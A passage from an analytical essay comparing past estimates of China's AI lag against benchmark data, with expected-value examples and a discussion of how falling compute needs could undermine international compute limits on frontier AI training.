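| Toner and colleagues, June 2023 | at least two or three years | no measurement | 14 months |
| Joe Tsai, April 2024 | two years | 13 months | seven to ten months |
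| Eric Schmidt, May 2024 | two or three years | 14 months | five to ten months |
| Recorded Future, May 2025 | three to six months | five months | eight to 12 months |

Epoch AI's data start in January 2023, so they can't show a two-year lag in June 2023. But GPT-4 was the best model when Toner and colleagues wrote, and a Chinese model passed it 14 months after GPT-4's release. The ranges for Tsai and Schmidt depend on whether Gemini 1.5 Pro counts as the leader. Google announced that model in February 2024 and fully released it in May.

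The first three estimates were too long by about ten months or more. Some of the error may come from Epoch AI's reliance on public tests, on which Chinese models tend to do relatively well. Open models' lags grew by four months on private tests, but adding that to Epoch AI's figure would still leave Tsai's estimate seven months too long.

The 2023 estimate was defensible when Toner and colleagues made it. Jeffrey Ding, one of the three, said in Asterisk's *What We Get Wrong About AI & China* that Chinese laboratories had taken one and a half to two years to match GPT-3. The lag then shrank, and people who relied on the older record were slow to notice. China did have difficulty getting advanced chips, as Tsai and Schmidt also pointed out, but this held Chinese companies back less than the two expected.

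Recorded Future was right about the age of China's capabilities, but its estimate would have been too optimistic about China if read as a forecast. OpenAI's o3 was the leading model at the time, and no Chinese model had passed it by December 2025. Kimi K2.6 had passed it by April 2026, a year after o3's release.

In November 2024, half a year after overestimating the gap, Schmidt made the opposite mistake by saying that the United States was falling behind China, as The Harvard Crimson (2024) reported. He said that he and other experts had known software would leak but had expected to restrict China's hardware, which "worked for a while". In a Bloomberg interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*, he said he had been wrong to put the gap at two to two and a half years, and that China seemed to have caught up or come very close. On Epoch AI's scores, China was then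 six to nine months behind.

Forecasters who gave probabilities also underrated China, though perhaps not by much. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In the next 12 months, will a Large Language Model built by* (2024) asked whether a Chinese model would reach the top three on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' blind votes. The 88 forecasters' combined estimate was 24% in November 2024 and 30% by the time the question closed. DeepSeek-R1 took third place on 23 January 2025, less than four months into the 12-month period.

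The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. The crowd's final forecast of 30% scored (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49, worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. But events with a 30% chance should happen three times in ten, so one such event is weak evidence that the crowd was wrong. The same event is much stronger evidence against the forecaster in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2024) who gave 4% and scored 0.92.

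### Why low odds of leading may still be right

Chinese models did not move into the lead after R1 ranked third. In the ranking for 16 to 22 November 2026, the best Chinese model was Kimi K3 in 22nd place, 39 points behind Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). By the usual formula for such ratings, users would prefer the Google model in about 56% of direct comparisons. The rank makes this small difference look larger because American companies each have several models on the list.

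Adopting and distilling other developers' models can keep a country close to the frontier for years but can't put it ahead. The frontier is also moving faster. The best score on Epoch AI's index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before (Epoch AI).

In January 2026, speakers who know the Chinese laboratories well said at the AGI-Next summit at Tsinghua University that a Chinese company had less than a 20% chance of overtaking companies such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind within three to five years. One suggested that even this might be highly optimistic, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, named computing power as the main disadvantage. These speakers know about distillation and efficient methods, so they can hardly have overlooked them, though they may also have given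 low odds because they wanted the government to help them get more chips.

State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* is less pessimistic. It argues that a Chinese laboratory could take a visible lead, but treats whether one will reach first place on a major leaderboard and hold it as still unresolved in 2026. Briefly topping one leaderboard would be much easier than having the most capable model overall.

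Other states may not be able to repeat China's success. An essay in American Affairs argues that only the United States and China can realistically bring together the talent, data, energy and computing power needed to compete at the frontier. The results from South Korea and France fit this view, although Motif 3 came closer to the frontier than expected for its budget. China's record is good evidence of what a large country with several well-funded laboratories can do, but weak evidence of what Switzerland or Singapore could do.

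Much of the disagreement about low estimates is therefore about whether success means getting close to the frontier or leading it. Toner and colleagues were wrong about how far behind China was, but they also thought that its reliance on foreign research would make it hard for Chinese companies to lead, and so far none has. Recorded Future thought China was only months behind but unlikely to overtake the United States for any sustained period by 2030.

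Whether a state counts as near-frontier also depends on the choice of test. DeepSeek V4 Pro was near-frontier on its developer's tests but not on those chosen by CAISI, so two forecasters could agree about the model and still disagree about whether China had near-frontier AI.

### What a state gives up by not trying

An example with made-up numbers shows how the level of success affects the value of trying. Suppose a state values leading at 100, having its own near-frontier model at 40, adapting other developers' models at 10, and having none of these at 0. If it tries to develop frontier AI, it expects the following:

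| Outcome | Value | Chance | Chance × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading | 100 | 1% | 1 |
| Near-frontier | 40 | 10% | 4 |
| Adapting others' models | 10 | 80% | 8 |
| Nothing | 0 | 9% | 0 |

The attempt is worth 13 before costs. A state that doesn't try can still adapt released models. If it succeeds at this 91% of the time, that option is worth 9.1, so the state gives up only 3.9 by not trying.

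If the chance of a near-frontier model rises to 30% and the chance of ending up with adapted models falls to 60%, the attempt is worth 19 and the state gives up 9.9, about two and a half times as much as before. The odds of leading are still only 1%. Underestimating the chance of a near-frontier model can therefore make an offer of compensation far too low, even when everyone agrees that the state almost certainly won't lead.

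The cost of trying can make the difference larger. If the attempt costs 5, trying would leave the state with a 10% chance worse off, so it gives up nothing by abstaining, while the state with a 30% chance gives up 4.9.

Open weights reduce what a state gives up by abstaining. Comparing the attempt with having no AI at all would put the loss at 13 instead of 3.9. If nobody released any weights, trying would be worth 5 and abstaining nothing, so the state would give up 5, assuming its chances of leading or getting near the frontier stayed the same. Those chances would probably fall, since the state would have fewer models to learn from.

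Other states could also compensate the state for abstaining by giving it better models to adapt. If those models were worth 14.3 instead of 10, abstaining would be worth 13, the same as trying. For the state with a 30% chance of a near-frontier model, they would have to be worth about 21.

These results depend on the values, which people dispute as much as the odds. If leading were worth 1,000, the state in the first case would give up 12.9, more than three quarters of it from its 1% chance of leading. Schmidt would probably favour a high value, since he told the Harvard audience that even a lead of a few months could be amplified. Someone who expects most of the benefit to come from using AI across the economy would choose a much lower value.

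### How an agreement would change the odds

Most estimates assume that the leaders will keep advancing. If the leaders agreed to stop, followers would have no stronger models to distil and fewer new methods to copy. Toner and colleagues compare Chinese developers to a slower cyclist in the leaders' slipstream, and expect them to slow down if the leaders do.

On the other hand, followers would have a fixed target. Suppose a state has a tenth of the leaders' compute and never buys another chip. If the leaders stopped improving their models, it could match them after 25 months at a catch-up rate of three, 15 months at six or nine months at 20. On these assumptions, it would never catch up without the agreement. The rate would probably be lower under an agreement, because the leaders do much of the research and their newest models are useful for distillation. At a rate of 1.5, catching up would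 take almost six years.

Existing weights would also keep their relative value for longer. If nobody trained anything better, Kimi K3.1 Pro would stay 31 points behind the best closed model on the Progress Index, although its lag in days would keep growing. Forecasters would have to define success by a fixed level of capability, because "within six months of the frontier" would no longer mean much.

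A fixed target makes it more attractive to stay outside the agreement. In the example, if the state's chance of leading rose from 1% to 5% and its chance of getting nothing fell by the same four percentage points, it would give up 7.9 instead of 3.9 by abstaining. This assumes that its chance of adapting released models if it abstains stays at 91%. The members would then have to offer or threaten more to get it to join.

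A latecomer might lose little by joining if the agreement limited only the size of training runs. Training Motif 3 took about 10^24 operations. A limit of 10^26 would stop the leaders long before it affected Motif, which could keep catching up within the rules.

### Why compute limits need tightening

That freedom would probably not last. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. The plan he considers would ban training runs above a compute threshold and move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. States would check each other's compliance.

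Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls three- to 60-fold a year. Developers could eventually train a dangerous model in a monitored data centre without exceeding the plan's threshold, so governments would have to lower it. Later, somebody could train such a model on a cluster too small for governments to monitor. If a single consumer chip became enough, limits on compute would no longer work.

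How much time this leaves depends on how much compute a dangerous model takes. In the discussion of backslashN's post about Anthropic's disclosure, one commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than supporters of a pause had assumed, so a pause couldn't last as long. Vladimir Nesov guessed that a model like Claude Fable 5.0 would take 10^26 operations even with newer methods.

Suppose 10^26 operations is enough for a dangerous model today and governments leave clusters of up to 100 chips unmonitored. At 10^15 useful operations a second per chip, such a cluster can perform about 3 × 10^24 operations in a year. The compute needed must fall 32-fold before the cluster can train the model in a year. This takes about three years at a catch-up rate of threefold a year, 18 months at tenfold and ten months at 60-fold. Reducing the limit to ten chips would add 25 months at the slowest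 rate, but only seven at the fastest.

A secret project might also combine several small clusters. Scher and Thiergart warn that distributed training could let groups of perhaps 5,000 chips carry out a large run together, so inspectors might have to monitor small data centres. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, which would make such joint runs harder.

For these reasons, Barnett thinks governments would probably have to restrict some AI research to hold back progress for more than a few months. This is convincing if a compute limit leaves little margin. If the limit is set at a third of the compute a dangerous model needs, the margin disappears in a year if that requirement falls threefold a year, and in about three months if it falls 60-fold a year. A larger margin could last for years at the slower rate. If research restrictions cut the rate to 1.5-fold a year,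 the 32-fold fall in the example would take eight and a half years.

Research restrictions would be hard to enforce. Barnett suggests tracking leading researchers and interviewing them regularly, which may be feasible because few people can advance the frontier. This would work much less well if AI systems could do the research themselves. States would also have to show that they had no secret programmes, and might refuse to let inspectors into military sites.

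These restrictions would take more from latecomers than a limit on large training runs would. They could prohibit work on efficient methods, which DeepSeek and Motif do well, and stop publication of the methods that smaller developers rely on. Barnett also wants governments to limit direct chip sales to small buyers and offer them cloud access instead. A state that accepted this could still use AI, but it would lose the independence of running open weights on its own machines. Compensation for joining would have to reflect these losses too.

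It is also easier to restrain the training of models than their use. Barnett notes that a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. If a developer released a dangerous model, states that could never have trained it could use it. Even if the developer kept it private and later deleted it, other governments might be unable to verify that no copies remained.

Barnett finds no reliable warning that restraint is about to become impossible, so he recommends acting early. The case for acting early is weaker if the catch-up rate is near three than if it is near 60, and the high estimates come from a method with known biases. But if governments wait for a precise estimate, the small clusters they would need to monitor may already have spread.

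A state's low odds of leading are therefore only partly reassuring. A state with a 1% chance of leading in 2028 could have a good chance of matching the frontier models of 2026 by then, including any dangerous capabilities they have.

### How to report the odds

A useful estimate specifies the level of success, the date and the test. It also gives a range and explains how the odds depend on access to other developers' models and methods. For South Korea, it might take this form:

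If Chinese laboratories keep publishing weights and methods, there is a 10 to 30% chance that by the end of 2028 a Korean company will have trained from scratch a model that matches, on private tests, a closed model no more than six months old. If they stop, the chance is 5 to 15%.

A forecaster should estimate a state's odds separately for continued publication and for an end to publication, because an agreement could change which condition applies. Suppose, using placeholder percentages, that a forecaster puts the odds at 20% if publication continues and 10% if it stops, and thinks there is a 70% chance that it will continue. The combined estimate is 17%. But if the agreement would end publication even for states that stay out, a state deciding whether to join should use 10%.

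Forecasters should also decide in advance what evidence would change their estimate, and by how much. Otherwise, a few impressive releases can cause a swing as large as Schmidt's in 2024. Suppose they give South Korea a 20% chance of succeeding by 2028, and their test is whether a Korean company will release a home-trained model by the end of 2027 that is at most eight months behind the frontier. They think this has a 60% chance of happening if South Korea is going to succeed and a 20% chance if it isn't. Their estimate should rise to 43% if the model appears and fall to 11% if it doesn't.
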